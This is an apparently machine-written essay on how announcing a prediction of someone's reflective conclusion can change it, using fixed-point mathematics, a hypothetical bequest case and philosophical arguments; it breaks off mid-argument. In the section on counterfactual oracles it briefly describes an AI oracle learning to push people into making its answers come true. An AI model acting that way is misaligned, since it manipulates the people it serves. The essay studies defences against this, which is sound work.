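# What a person would endorse after reflection when predicting the answer can change it

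## How announcing a predicted conclusion can change it

Reflective endorsement is what a person would approve of after thinking longer, with more information and better arguments. It can differ from what the person wants now, because that wish may be hasty or ill-informed. Philosophers, doctors and AI developers use it as a standard for acting on someone else's behalf. Anyone who uses this standard has to predict what the person would conclude, because the person has not yet done this thinking and may never do it. If the person hears the prediction, it becomes one more thing for them to consider, and it can change the conclusion they reach.

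Yudkowsky (2004), an AI theorist, gives one of the simplest cases in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Most people would say that Fred "would want" box B, and working that out takes hardly any forecasting. Yudkowsky then asks what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be, and he proposes the answer as the goal for a superintelligent AI. Everyday cases fall between these two in how much forecasting they take. A friend who warns that you will regret selling the house is forecasting your considered judgment, and so is a financial adviser who talks a client out of a panic sale.

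Hospitals need such forecasts when a patient cannot decide. In many countries a relative must then choose as the patient would have chosen, a principle called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the principle into a "counterfactual question", what the patient would have decided if able to, and the moral claim that the answer should determine the choice. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) that relatives often struggle with the question. An earlier proposal would have an algorithm infer the answer from the known preferences of similar people. The personalised version would use a language model fine-tuned on data about the individual patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) likens this model to a "digital psychological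 twin".

AI developers apply the standard to people who are in conversation with the AI. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, treats reliance on the model as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it.

Telling someone what they would conclude after reflection can change what they conclude. This can happen with a friend, a client or a chatbot user, but not with an unconscious patient, who can't hear the forecast. The predictor is whoever or whatever makes the forecast. An announcement occurs when the predictor tells the person, before they finish reflecting, what conclusion to expect. The unannounced conclusion is the one the person would reach without being told.

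Suppose Ana is deciding whether to leave most of her estate to charity, and has given herself a few months to think it over. A predictor who knows her well, such as her sister, a statistician or a language model, can tell her now what she will conclude or keep quiet.

If telling Ana makes a difference, the forecast is a performative prediction, meaning one that influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a mathematical framework for such cases in machine learning, gives the example of a bank that estimates a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. In a survey of the field, also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a traffic service whose prediction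 that a road will be empty leads drivers to fill it.

### Two verdicts and eight ways of responding

Suppose first that Ana's reflection can end only in verdict A, leaving most of the estate to charity, or verdict B, leaving most of it to her family. She may hear no prediction, a prediction of A, or a prediction of B. She could reach either verdict in each of these three conditions, so her responses can follow eight patterns.

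| How Ana responds | Told nothing | Told A | Told B | Verdicts that come true if announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes A whatever she hears | A | A | A | A |
| Concludes B whatever she hears | B | B | B | B |
| Any forecast tips her from A to B | A | B | B | B |
| Any forecast tips her from B to A | B | A | A | A |
| Would conclude A alone, but follows a forecast | A | A | B | A and B |
| Would conclude B alone, but follows a forecast | B | A | B | A and B |
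| Would conclude A alone, but defies a forecast | A | B | A | Neither |
| Would conclude B alone, but defies a forecast | B | B | A | Neither |

A predicted conclusion is self-consistent if the person would still reach it after hearing the prediction. If Ana would reach the same conclusion whatever she heard, that conclusion is the only self-consistent one, and it is also the one she would reach if she heard no prediction. In that case, as with an eclipse, announcing the prediction doesn't change the outcome.

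In the odder patterns, any forecast changes Ana's conclusion. For example, she might choose the charity if she heard no forecast, but find either forecast unsettling enough that she talks to her children and then leaves them the money. A predictor who keeps quiet would then be correct to expect the charity, but one who announces a forecast could be correct only by naming the children, so two predictors could disagree and both be correct about what Ana would conclude.

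If Ana follows forecasts, perhaps because she takes them as evidence of what her own values support, then either announcement will turn out true. No one will be able to tell from what happens later that the predictor chose the wrong one.

If Ana defies forecasts, any forecast announced to her will be false. The economist Bryan Caplan used this kind of defiance on a podcast to argue for free will. If physics fixed what he would do, he argued, someone should be able to tell him in advance, and he would then do the opposite. *Fixed points and free will*, a blog post written in reply, points out that a simple deterministic program can do the same by reading a 0 or a 1 and printing the other. Anybody can read its code, but nobody can truthfully tell it what it will print. The two defiant patterns are therefore no evidence that Ana is unpredictable. A predictor can know exactly what she will do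 in each condition and still have no true forecast to announce to her. Yudkowsky has a related category, "muddle", for a person who would not want a banana on getting one and would complain on not getting one, though in that example the banana rather than a forecast changes the preference.

In four of the eight patterns, the two in which any forecast changes Ana's verdict and the two in which she defies the forecast, announcing the verdict she would have reached without hearing a forecast makes that prediction false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls a prediction "strongly reflexive" if spreading it is enough to make it false when it would otherwise have been true, or true when it would otherwise have been false. But Kopec thinks this definition is too strict to be of much use, and gives the example of an election in which Smith leads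 Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith is better than 99.9 per cent certain to win. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones, who is now better than 99.9 per cent certain to win. The broadcast changed the odds but did not guarantee the result, because all ten coins could still favour Smith. Kopec therefore adds the "weakly reflexive" prediction, whose announcement changes the probability of the predicted event.

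### When the forecast is a probability

Ana is better described in the same way. Where her thinking ends may depend on which friend she happens to have lunch with, or on which argument comes to her on a sleepless night, and even an excellent predictor may have only odds to offer. Yudkowsky calls this "spread": a person might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. So let the announcement be a number p, the probability that Ana will endorse the bequest to charity, and let f(p) be the probability that she does endorse it after hearing p. The rule f is her response function. For the example, let it be

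f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The curve comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), where it describes a bank run. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run, and depositors read it and decide whether to withdraw their money. In Ana's case, the feedback depends on one person's reaction instead of a crowd's. She begins to picture the gift and plan around it when told that she will very probably give, but starts to see the idea as a passing enthusiasm when told that she probably won't. The curve's numbers aren't based on anything about wills or charities. It shows only what can happen if forecasts influence people enough, and experiments are needed to find out how much they actually do.

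| Announced probability p | Probability f(p) that Ana then endorses the bequest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.55 | 0.538 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

When p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets in the formula is zero, so the correction is zero and f(p) = p. These values are the fixed points of the curve, the numerical counterpart of self-consistent conclusions. For example, if the predictor says 0.9, Ana's chance of endorsing the bequest is 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues treat a fixed point as the standard of honesty for a forecaster whose predictions can affect the outcome, because the reported number then matches what the forecaster believes after reporting it.

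The three fixed points differ in what happens when the predictor is slightly off. Suppose the predictor tries a number, works out how Ana would respond to it, uses the result as the next number to try, and repeats. The slope of f, the amount by which Ana's probability moves for each unit of movement in the announcement, determines whether an error shrinks or grows. At 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so each round cuts a small error to about two fifths of its size. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so a small error shrinks more slowly. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so a small error grows. A predictor who tries 0.59 gets a response of about 0.588, and one who tries 0.61 gets about 0.612, both further from 0.6 than the number tried. So 0.1 and 0.9 are stable fixed points and 0.6 is unstable. Announcing 0.6 would be accurate, but a predictor using this method will find it only by starting there. Every starting number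 below 0.6 eventually leads to 0.1, and every one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. The set of starting numbers that lead to a given stable fixed point is its basin of attraction.

These rounds are better imagined as taking place in the predictor's head, or in a simulation, than as a series of announcements to Ana. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same prediction always produces the same response, however often it is announced. That may be a fair approximation for a bank that retrains its credit model on new customers each year, but Ana would remember the earlier forecasts. By the third revised forecast, she would be responding to the revisions as well as to the latest number, and f describes only the effect of a single announcement.

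The curve gives the probability that Ana endorses the bequest after hearing a forecast p, so the case where she hears no forecast needs a separate assumption. Suppose she is then slightly more likely than not to endorse the bequest, with probability 0.55. A forecast of 0.55 is exactly right if the predictor keeps it secret, but announcing it makes it wrong, because the probability becomes f(0.55), which is about 0.538.

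The error is just over one percentage point, small enough that a practical person might ignore it, but trying to remove it changes the forecast drastically. If the predictor replaces 0.55 with 0.538, Ana's response to the new forecast would be about 0.524. Repeating the correction gives 0.505, then 0.483, and after fourteen rounds the forecast is near 0.11. It has moved from a slight lean towards the charity to a prediction that she is unlikely to give. Starting from 0.62, the same procedure raises the forecast towards 0.9.

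Tolerating small errors does not help much either. On this curve, no announcement misses by more than about eight points, and announcing zero produces the largest miss. A predictor who accepts errors of up to ten points could therefore tell Ana any number and count it as a success. Oesterheld and colleagues accept a forecast close to a fixed point as good enough to act on, which is reasonable for a reader who wants to know how likely a bank run is, but here that standard does not rule out any answer about what Ana would endorse.

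### Why some announcement always comes true, and when only one does

When the announcement is a probability, Ana's curve must have at least one fixed point as long as f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement never makes the response jump. A defiant Ana had no fixed point when the announcement had to be one of two verdicts.

A graph that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use in their survey shows why at least one announced probability must match its result, making it a fixed point. The horizontal axis is the announced probability and the vertical axis is the resulting probability, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Ana's response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. Such a line can't start below the diagonal, because no probability is less than 0, or end above it, because none is more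 than 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Ana's line starts at 0.081 and ends at 0.946, crossing the diagonal downwards at 0.1, upwards at 0.6 and downwards again at 0.9. A line must be steeper than the diagonal to cross it upwards, which is why the middle fixed point is the unstable one.

This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed point theorem. The general theorem covers cases where Ana has more than two options, such as the charity, her family and her old university, and the predictor announces a probability for each.

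Social scientists used the theorem to answer the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible in principle because an authoritative published forecast would change the activity it described. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. They showed that a correct public prediction of a commodity's price exists if the function linking the published price to the actual price is continuous and bounded. Herbert Simon published the same argument that year for election forecasts, where a poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon were asking whether even one published forecast could come true. In Ana's case, three forecasts would each come true if published, a difficulty they did not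 address.

One limit of the proof, when applied to a single person, is that it requires continuity. The cosmologist John D. Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He is right about yes-or-no forecasts, as the defiant rows of the table show. Forecasting a probability instead answers his objection, but only if the person's response varies smoothly with the forecast. *Fixed points and free will* describes a person who picks one option outright when told the odds are near even, and chooses at random when told they are lopsided. Suppose Ana certainly endorses the bequest on hearing any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and tosses a coin on hearing any other. No forecast can then be correct, because a forecast within that range makes the true probability 1 and a forecast outside it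 makes the true probability 0.5. The post doubts that such jumps are physically possible, and it may be right, but a very steep response would be nearly as awkward for a predictor, and people do seem to treat 49 per cent and 51 per cent as different kinds of news.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may choose among announcements at random can always be right on average, even when the response to the announcement jumps. For the coin-tossing Ana, the forecaster could announce 0.60 about one time in five and 0.61 the rest of the time. Over many such Anas, the average forecast would equal the average result. This does little for Ana, because each individual Ana would still have heard a number that was false for her. Perdomo's method also learns from repeated trials, and Ana makes this decision once.

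The other limit is the forecaster's knowledge. A proof that a correct prediction exists does not identify that prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the entire response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may therefore never learn which prediction would have been correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already narrowed the existence result by showing that, in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

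Palacio-Vera's remark about belief raises a problem in Ana's case. If the correct announcement depends on how much the hearer trusts the forecaster, then Ana's response to a prediction depends on whether it comes from her sister or an unfamiliar app. A conclusion that is self-consistent when her sister announces it need not be self-consistent when the app does. The self-consistent conclusions therefore depend partly on who makes the prediction, although they were supposed to be facts about what Ana would endorse.

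The number of fixed points depends on how strongly Ana responds to the announcement. If 0.2 and 0.7 were both fixed points, raising the announcement from 0.2 to 0.7 would raise her probability by the same 0.5, so her curve would have an average slope of 1 between them. A curve whose slope is below 1 everywhere can therefore have at most one fixed point. The slope of Ana's curve exceeds 1 between 0.3 and roughly 0.77. For example, raising the announcement by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7, raises her probability by 0.242, from 0.476 to 0.718.

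By Banach's fixed-point theorem, if the slope of f stays between −c and c for some fixed c below 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated correction converges to it from any starting number. Suppose Ana were less impressionable, with f(p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. Starting from 0.55, the predictor would try 0.51, then 0.502, and converge to 0.5. Without the bound on downward slopes, repeated correction can fail even when there is only one fixed point. A contrarian with f(p) = 1 − p has its only fixed point at 0.5, but a predictor who starts at 0.3 will alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever.

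If an announced forecast affects Ana only weakly, only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it stays accurate after it is announced. That forecast can still differ from the probability when nothing is announced. For the less impressionable Ana, the self-consistent forecast is 0.5, but the unannounced probability might be 0.55. That gap may be too small to matter. With the original curve, the gaps are large, and the self-consistent forecasts also differ from one another.

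### Which number is Ana's?

Four numbers are now correct for the original Ana under different conditions. The figure is 0.55 if the predictor stays silent, while 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are each correct if announced. One of these announcements would make Ana nearly certain to keep the money in the family, and another would make her nearly certain to give it away. A predictor who knows the whole curve and the figure for silence knows everything about her that the example contains. The remaining question is which of the numbers, if any, represents what she would endorse on reflection.

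One answer is 0.55, because what Ana "would" conclude means what she would conclude if nobody told her the forecast. A second is that the right forecast must remain true if she hears it, and that a selection rule should pick one of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A third is that Ana would endorse the whole set of self-consistent conclusions, and that no fact favours one of them over the others. A fourth is that nothing is settled until Ana decides. On this view, all four numbers describe how she might be led to a conclusion, but none is yet her conclusion.

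## The case for what the person would conclude if told nothing

When relatives ask what an unconscious patient would have decided, they are asking what the patient would conclude if told nothing. The simplest answer in Ana's case is that her sister should ask the same question, because she wants to know where Ana's own thinking leads. What Ana would do after hearing her sister's opinion depends partly on her sister.

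This answer gives a predictor one target in every case. The original Ana has three self-consistent forecasts and the coin-tossing Ana has none, but each has a single probability of endorsing the bequest if told nothing. For the original Ana, it is 0.55. The predictor needs no rule for choosing among forecasts, and can test the answer by sometimes withholding a forecast and seeing what the person concludes.

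Having a single target distinguishes the unannounced conclusion less than it seems to. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats each forecast that an AI system releases as an intervention, an action whose effects the system can predict like those of any other action. Each possible announcement then has one predicted result. If the predictor tells Ana 0.3, her probability becomes 0.246, which is as definite as the 0.55 if she is told nothing. Silence has the advantage that nobody has to choose a number to tell her, and defenders of the unannounced conclusion want to keep that choice out of the answer.

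### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

AI researchers designed a predictor with this target because they worried about manipulation. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded whenever its answer comes true might learn to give answers that push people to make them true. The paper's "counterfactual oracle" removes this incentive by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

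Someone asks the oracle about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and it produces a number o. A random device then determines whether anybody will see o. Usually people see it, but only after the designers have switched the oracle off with a reward of zero, whatever happens later. Occasionally the device triggers an "erasure", which keeps o hidden from everyone. Once the true value of F is known, an automatic system scores the oracle on how close o was.

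The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Only erased episodes count, so the expected reward is highest when o equals the mean of F given an erasure. Nobody has read o in those episodes, so o can't affect F, and the loop that produced Ana's fixed points disappears. For a yes-or-no question, F is 1 or 0 and its mean is a probability, so the oracle's best answer about Ana is 0.55.

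Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because the company then earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned anyway plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6, for example, earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was hidden. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not when its forecasts were published.

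That company also has a self-consistent forecast, 10.5, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. An investor who wants the published figure to be accurate should prefer 10.5, while someone who wants to know how the business would do without the publicity should prefer 6. Ana's sister arguably wants the equivalent of the 6.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) later dropped the reward. In this version, a system predicts the next item in a series of observations as though it had just received a message that its output would go unseen. Armstrong argues that people can easily understand such a prediction, since it describes what would have happened had they not seen it. Comparing the system's predictions with and without the message also shows how far an announcement could move the outcome. In Ana's case, comparing 0.55 with 0.1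 and 0.9 would warn her sister how much the outcome depends on whether she speaks.

The method works only if Ana learns nothing about the hidden forecast. A sister who knows the forecast may give it away with a smile, even if she says nothing. If she keeps quiet only when the forecast is awkward, Ana can learn to infer that from her silence. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, sets out the matching requirements for machine learning. The system must be unable to tell which episodes will count for training, and its answer must not influence whoever records the true outcome. For Ana, this means that a stranger should hold the forecast, draw lots on whether to reveal it, and have someone else write down what she decides.

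Another design would never withhold the answer from users. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so users can always read the answer. But then there are no real cases in which the user was told nothing to compare with the forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also suggests asking an AI how likely an event is on the assumption that its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it at once. According to the paper, if that assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. An app that had told every past user what they would conclude would be close to this situation, since it would have no record of anyone deciding without being told.

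Even with real erasures, the test gives less evidence about Ana than about people like her, because she makes this decision once and can't both hear the forecast and not hear it. A predictor can only find many people whose figure is 0.55, tell them nothing, and check whether about 55 in every 100 endorse the bequest. A large effect of announcements would show up quickly, but the gap on Ana's curve is small. Her probability is 0.55 in silence and 0.538 after an announcement of 0.55, a difference that would need about 14,000 people in each group to reach twice its standard error. Even a perfect score would not show that 0.55 was right for Ana, since half the people in the group could have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.2.

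### Asking the person one time in a hundred

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, proposed a scheme that aims directly at what a person would think after reflection. It begins by defining "considered judgment". Someone has a few days to answer a question, with the help of books, friends, experiments and a program, J. They can ask J any other question and immediately get their own considered judgment on it. R[J] stands for the answers the person gives with J's help. If R[J] = J, the person's further thinking changes none of J's answers, and J reflects their considered judgment.

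To build J, Christiano assumes a very good prediction algorithm and a log of past questions and answers. When a new question comes in, the program predicts the next log entry, which amounts to predicting the person's answer. It returns that prediction 99% of the time and asks the person the other 1%. When asked, the person spends a few days on the question, consulting the program about related matters, and their answer goes into the log. If the algorithm predicts these entries perfectly, its answers are the ones the person would have given.

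Christiano noticed that the choice of questions for this one-in-a-hundred check matters a great deal. If the program draws them at random from all possible strings of text, nearly all will be gibberish, and it could predict 99.999 per cent of the answers correctly while getting every meaningful question wrong. He proposes having the program predict which question the person would ask it while working on something else, and using that question for the check, so that the check's questions resemble the real ones.

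The random check plays the same role as Armstrong's erasures. Wei Dai points out that a related proposal of Christiano's, "counterfactual oversight", is the counterfactual oracle applied to imitating people. In the considered-judgment scheme, though, people hear predictions about themselves, because every answer they get from J is a prediction of their own view. For example, Ana might ask whether duties to family outweigh duties to strangers and read a prediction of what she would say after a few days' thought, which is an announcement even if it concerns a different question.

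Fixed points then become a problem again, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some J satisfies R[J] = J, provided J may answer at random, but doesn't guarantee only one. Christiano describes a possible text that works like a virus, in that anyone who reads it as the answer to one question gives it as the answer to whatever they are working on. A program that always returned this text would satisfy the definition. He thought such an extreme case was unlikely, and hoped that people could catch it by examining their own reasoning in enough detail. If they couldn't, he would restrict the scheme to questions that lead only to simpler ones, in chains that end.

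That restriction removes the ambiguity. The person answers the simplest questions without consulting any predictions, those answers determine the answers to questions one level up, and so on until only one J is consistent with them. Ana could ask about her children's finances, but she couldn't ask, even indirectly, what she will conclude about the bequest. Christiano's scheme must therefore bar that question to find what she would conclude without hearing her conclusion predicted.

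### The shy chameleon and the sorcerer's glass

Philosophers often explain what something is like by describing what would happen to it in an imagined situation. For example, Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* considers the definition that a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. Suppose a shy chameleon is green when alone but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. The definition implies that the chameleon is always red, because it would look red if anyone looked. Philosophers call this mistake, in which the imagined situation changes the thing it was meant to reveal, the conditional fallacy. Suikkanen traces its discovery to Robert Shope in 1978.

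Telling Ana a forecast is a lot like looking at the chameleon that changes colour when seen. If she would favour the charity when left alone but her family on hearing any forecast, defining her view by what she says after a forecast seems to capture the forecast's effect on her rather than the view she would reach without it.

Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) offers an even closer parallel. A sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and has resolved that if anyone strikes it, he will instantly make it unbreakable with a spell. The glass would not break if struck. Yet it is physically identical to the other fragile glasses from the same production line, and the sorcerer has so far only watched. Lewis concludes that it is still fragile. A disposition that would vanish as soon as anyone tested it is called "finkish".

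Ana's sister can play the sorcerer's role. She has resolved to announce her forecast as soon as Ana begins to think seriously about the will, and the announcement would turn Ana towards the family. So if Ana reflected, she would choose the family. By Lewis's reasoning, Ana is still disposed to choose the charity, since her sister's plan is what would stop her. This is probably the best philosophical argument for favouring what a person would conclude if told nothing, because it attributes that conclusion to Ana's own disposition and treats the announcement as outside interference.

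The argument is weaker when the change comes from Ana herself. Lewis allows that an object can have opposite dispositions if one of its properties would make it break when struck and another would remove that property before it broke. Although Ana's sister supplies the forecast, Ana's tendency to reconsider when told what she will do is as much part of her character as her sympathy for the charity.

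Reflection can also change Ana. Several months of reading about famine relief could give her concerns she doesn't have now, and then even the conclusion she would reach if told nothing would reflect the concerns of someone slightly different from the woman who has to sign the will. The conditional fallacy threatens any standard based on what a person would think in improved conditions, whether or not anyone announces a prediction.

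Lewis's repair is to hold the relevant property fixed. A glass is fragile if it has some property that would combine with a blow to make it break, if the glass were struck and the property lasted long enough. For Ana, the corresponding question is what she would conclude if she reflected while keeping her present values. Lewis also explains why we can't hold everything fixed, because a glass whose whole inner state stayed the same could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it would never break. Likewise, if Ana kept every present attitude, she could never change her mind. Somebody has to decide which of her attitudes are values and which are opinions that reflection may revise, and Lewis's analysis of glass doesn't help with that decision.

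### An adviser in place of a model

Another repair, in Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995), treats the ideal self as an adviser rather than a model to copy. Suikkanen describes a squash player who, after losing a match, can't shake hands with the winner without losing his temper and hitting her. A calm and rational version of him would shake hands. If the player should copy that version, he should offer his hand, even though he would then hit her. As an adviser, the calm version considers the player as he really is and wants him to walk straight off the court.

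Peter Railton had proposed something similar in 1986. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* quotes a passage in which Railton asks what a person would want to pursue if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". The ideal self judges the actual person's situation, which the idealisation does not change.

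Using the advice that a fully reflective Ana would give helps the actual Ana as long as the predictor doesn't tell her what it is. Suppose that an Ana who had thought everything through would happily give the money to the charity, but knows that the actual Ana would lie awake worrying about her children. She might then recommend a smaller gift than she would make herself. A trustee acting for Ana could use that recommendation without telling her anything.

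Advising Ana is harder, because the adviser must take into account how she will react to the advice. Take the version of Ana who would choose the charity if told nothing but defies any forecast, and suppose she defies advice too. If an adviser who thinks the charity is right says so, Ana will give the money to the family. If the adviser recommends the family instead, Ana will give to the charity, but the recommendation will be insincere. The only honest way for the adviser to get that result is to keep quiet, which leaves Ana with the conclusion she would reach if told nothing.

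Bernard Williams set a condition that makes this worse. In a passage David Sobel quotes, Williams holds that if a person has a reason to do something, it must be possible for them to do it for that reason. Defiant Ana can't give to the charity for the reason that her wiser self recommends it, because learning of the recommendation would stop her. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends the adviser model and argues that the advice is tied so closely to the actual person's psychology that it can only yield reasons connected to that person's own motivation. But advice that closely fits Ana's psychology can still stop working once she hears it, and the close fit may be the adviser's reason not to speak.

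The adviser must also reach her own view before she can advise anyone. If Ana's undisturbed reflection leads to the charity with probability 0.55, the adviser has a 55 per cent chance of favouring the charity and a 45 per cent chance of not favouring it. Calling her an adviser doesn't settle which of these two possible advisers Ana should listen to.

An adviser also can't endorse anything on Ana's behalf. Suikkanen discusses a parallel difficulty for a theory on which an act is wrong if perfectly rational versions of us would agree to live by a code forbidding it. Those ideal people can agree on how they themselves will live, but only we can agree to live by their code ourselves. Similarly, a wiser Ana may want the actual Ana to approve of the gift, but that doesn't mean the actual Ana approves of it.

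### What silence leaves open

The condition "if nobody told her" rules out telling Ana the prediction but leaves the rest of her months of reflection unspecified. Suppose she has a 0.7 chance of endorsing the bequest if she happens to hear the case for the charity first, and a 0.4 chance if she hears the case for her children first. If ordinary life makes each order equally likely, her overall chance is 0.55. A solicitor whose checklist always begins with dependants would lower it to 0.4 without predicting anything, so Ana's conclusion can be free of the predictor's influence and still depend on the solicitor's.

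Defenders can fairly reply that every rival answer has the same gap. Ana's response to an announcement of 0.9 also depends on whom she has lunch with that week, so her whole curve rests on some assumption about the order in which she hears arguments. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer a self-consistent forecast. But 0.55 still needs a description of the reflection behind it, covering which arguments Ana hears, from whom, and over how long.

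Keeping all predictions out of that description would be odd. Friends often say "you'll regret it", and people who take advice seriously usually count this as part of thinking something over. Ana will also make forecasts about herself, which no one can erase. In the second month, for example, she may notice that she is obviously going to give the money away. So the unannounced conclusion can at most be what she would reach without the forecasts of one particular predictor or a listed group of predictors.

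With more than one oracle, erasing an answer may not ensure that people are told nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a question to a second oracle after the first one's answer has been erased. The first oracle may anticipate this, and will then predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer instead of what they wanted to know, which is what happens when they read no answer.

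Rival predictors can create the same problem even if no one asks twice. Suppose two apps make forecasts for thousands of people who all respond exactly as Ana does. Each app withholds its forecast from one person in ten, chosen independently, and learns only from those people. Both start with a forecast of 0.55, the correct probability for people who hear no forecast. But nine in ten of the people in each app's withheld group have heard 0.55 from the other app, which lowers their probability to 0.538. Each app therefore observes an average of about 0.539 and lowers its forecast to match. The lower forecasts reduce the next group's probability further, and both apps end up near 0.19. They no longer report what people would conclude if told nothing, even though both have followed the rules of a counterfactual oracle.

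The apps could avoid this by drawing lots together, so that the same people get no forecast from either. Both would then stay at 0.55. But the competitors would have to cooperate, and they would also have to know about every other source of forecasts their users consult.

### A forecast that is true only until Ana hears it

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to predicting what a person would conclude if told nothing. A person who asks an oracle a question expects to read the answer, so an answer that assumes they never read it is about a situation they were never going to be in. Heitzig argues that this counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what the person believes.

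This seems right for a bank run, because a depositor who reads a newspaper's forecast wants to know what will happen now that everybody has read it. It is less clearly right for Ana, because what someone would endorse on reflection was hypothetical to begin with. Few people would say that an accurate account of what an unconscious patient would have wanted describes the wrong world, even though the patient never forms that wish.

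Ana's sister could also word the forecast differently. "You will probably endorse the bequest, with a chance of 0.55" becomes slightly false when Ana hears it, so her sister could instead say, "If nobody had told you anything, your chance of endorsing it would have been 0.55." That stays true whatever Ana does next, although hearing it may still influence her, perhaps just as strongly. A predictor can therefore truthfully tell Ana what she would have concluded if told nothing, as long as the predictor presents it as a hypothetical and not as a forecast of what she will do now.

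It is harder to say whether she should care about that path. The drop from 0.55 to 0.538 is hardly a rejection. But suppose Ana would choose the charity if told nothing and the family after any forecast. Her sister tells her, truthfully, that she would have chosen the charity. Ana talks to her children and replies that she now sees why that would have been a mistake. Reflection is supposed to add information, and Ana now has one more piece of it than she would have had if told nothing. If her sister insists that Ana still "really" endorses the charity, she is favoring the choice Ana would have made with less information.

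Someone who defends the conclusion Ana would reach if told nothing has to argue that the forecast was not the relevant kind of information. Ana learned something about herself from it, but nothing about the charity's work or her children's needs, so on this view it disturbed her thinking without improving it. That may be true if she changes her mind out of contrariness. It is much less convincing if she heard the forecast, went to see her children and learned something there. Someone who wants an answer that Ana could hear and still accept might instead treat 0.55 as a first guess and keep correcting it for the effect of announcing it, although on her curve those corrections lead down to 0.1.

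## The case for singling out one self-consistent conclusion

If Ana consults her sister or an AI model about her will, she will think about what they tell her. A self-consistent forecast of her conclusion stays correct however long she compares it with her own thinking, and nobody has to hide anything from her to keep it correct. A statement of what she would have concluded if she had been told nothing also stays true, but she can no longer reflect under those conditions, and she may reasonably want to know what she will conclude now.

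The mathematician John Nash made similar demands of predictions about games. In a passage that van Damme quotes in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), Nash requires a rational prediction to be unique, to be usable by the players, and to give none of them a reason to depart from it once they know it. These demands lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. But many games have several equilibria, and van Damme concludes that Nash's argument only makes sense if a theory selects one of them in each game. Ana's curve has the same problem, since 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true if announced.

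Choosing among self-consistent outcomes is often easy. Every country has picked a side of the road to drive on, and either side works because drivers only need to match each other. But all three forecasts would match what Ana then does, so a selection rule must also find the one that best represents her.

### Five rules and three answers

The most natural rule is probably to choose the fixed point closest to what Ana would conclude if told nothing. Her unannounced probability is 0.55, which is 0.05 from the fixed point at 0.6, 0.35 from the one at 0.9 and 0.45 from the one at 0.1, so the nearest is 0.6. But 0.6 is unstable, and the nearest stable fixed point is 0.9.

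Repeated prediction starts at Ana's unannounced probability of 0.55, and its corrections lead down to 0.1. If that probability had been 0.65, the corrections would have led up to 0.9.

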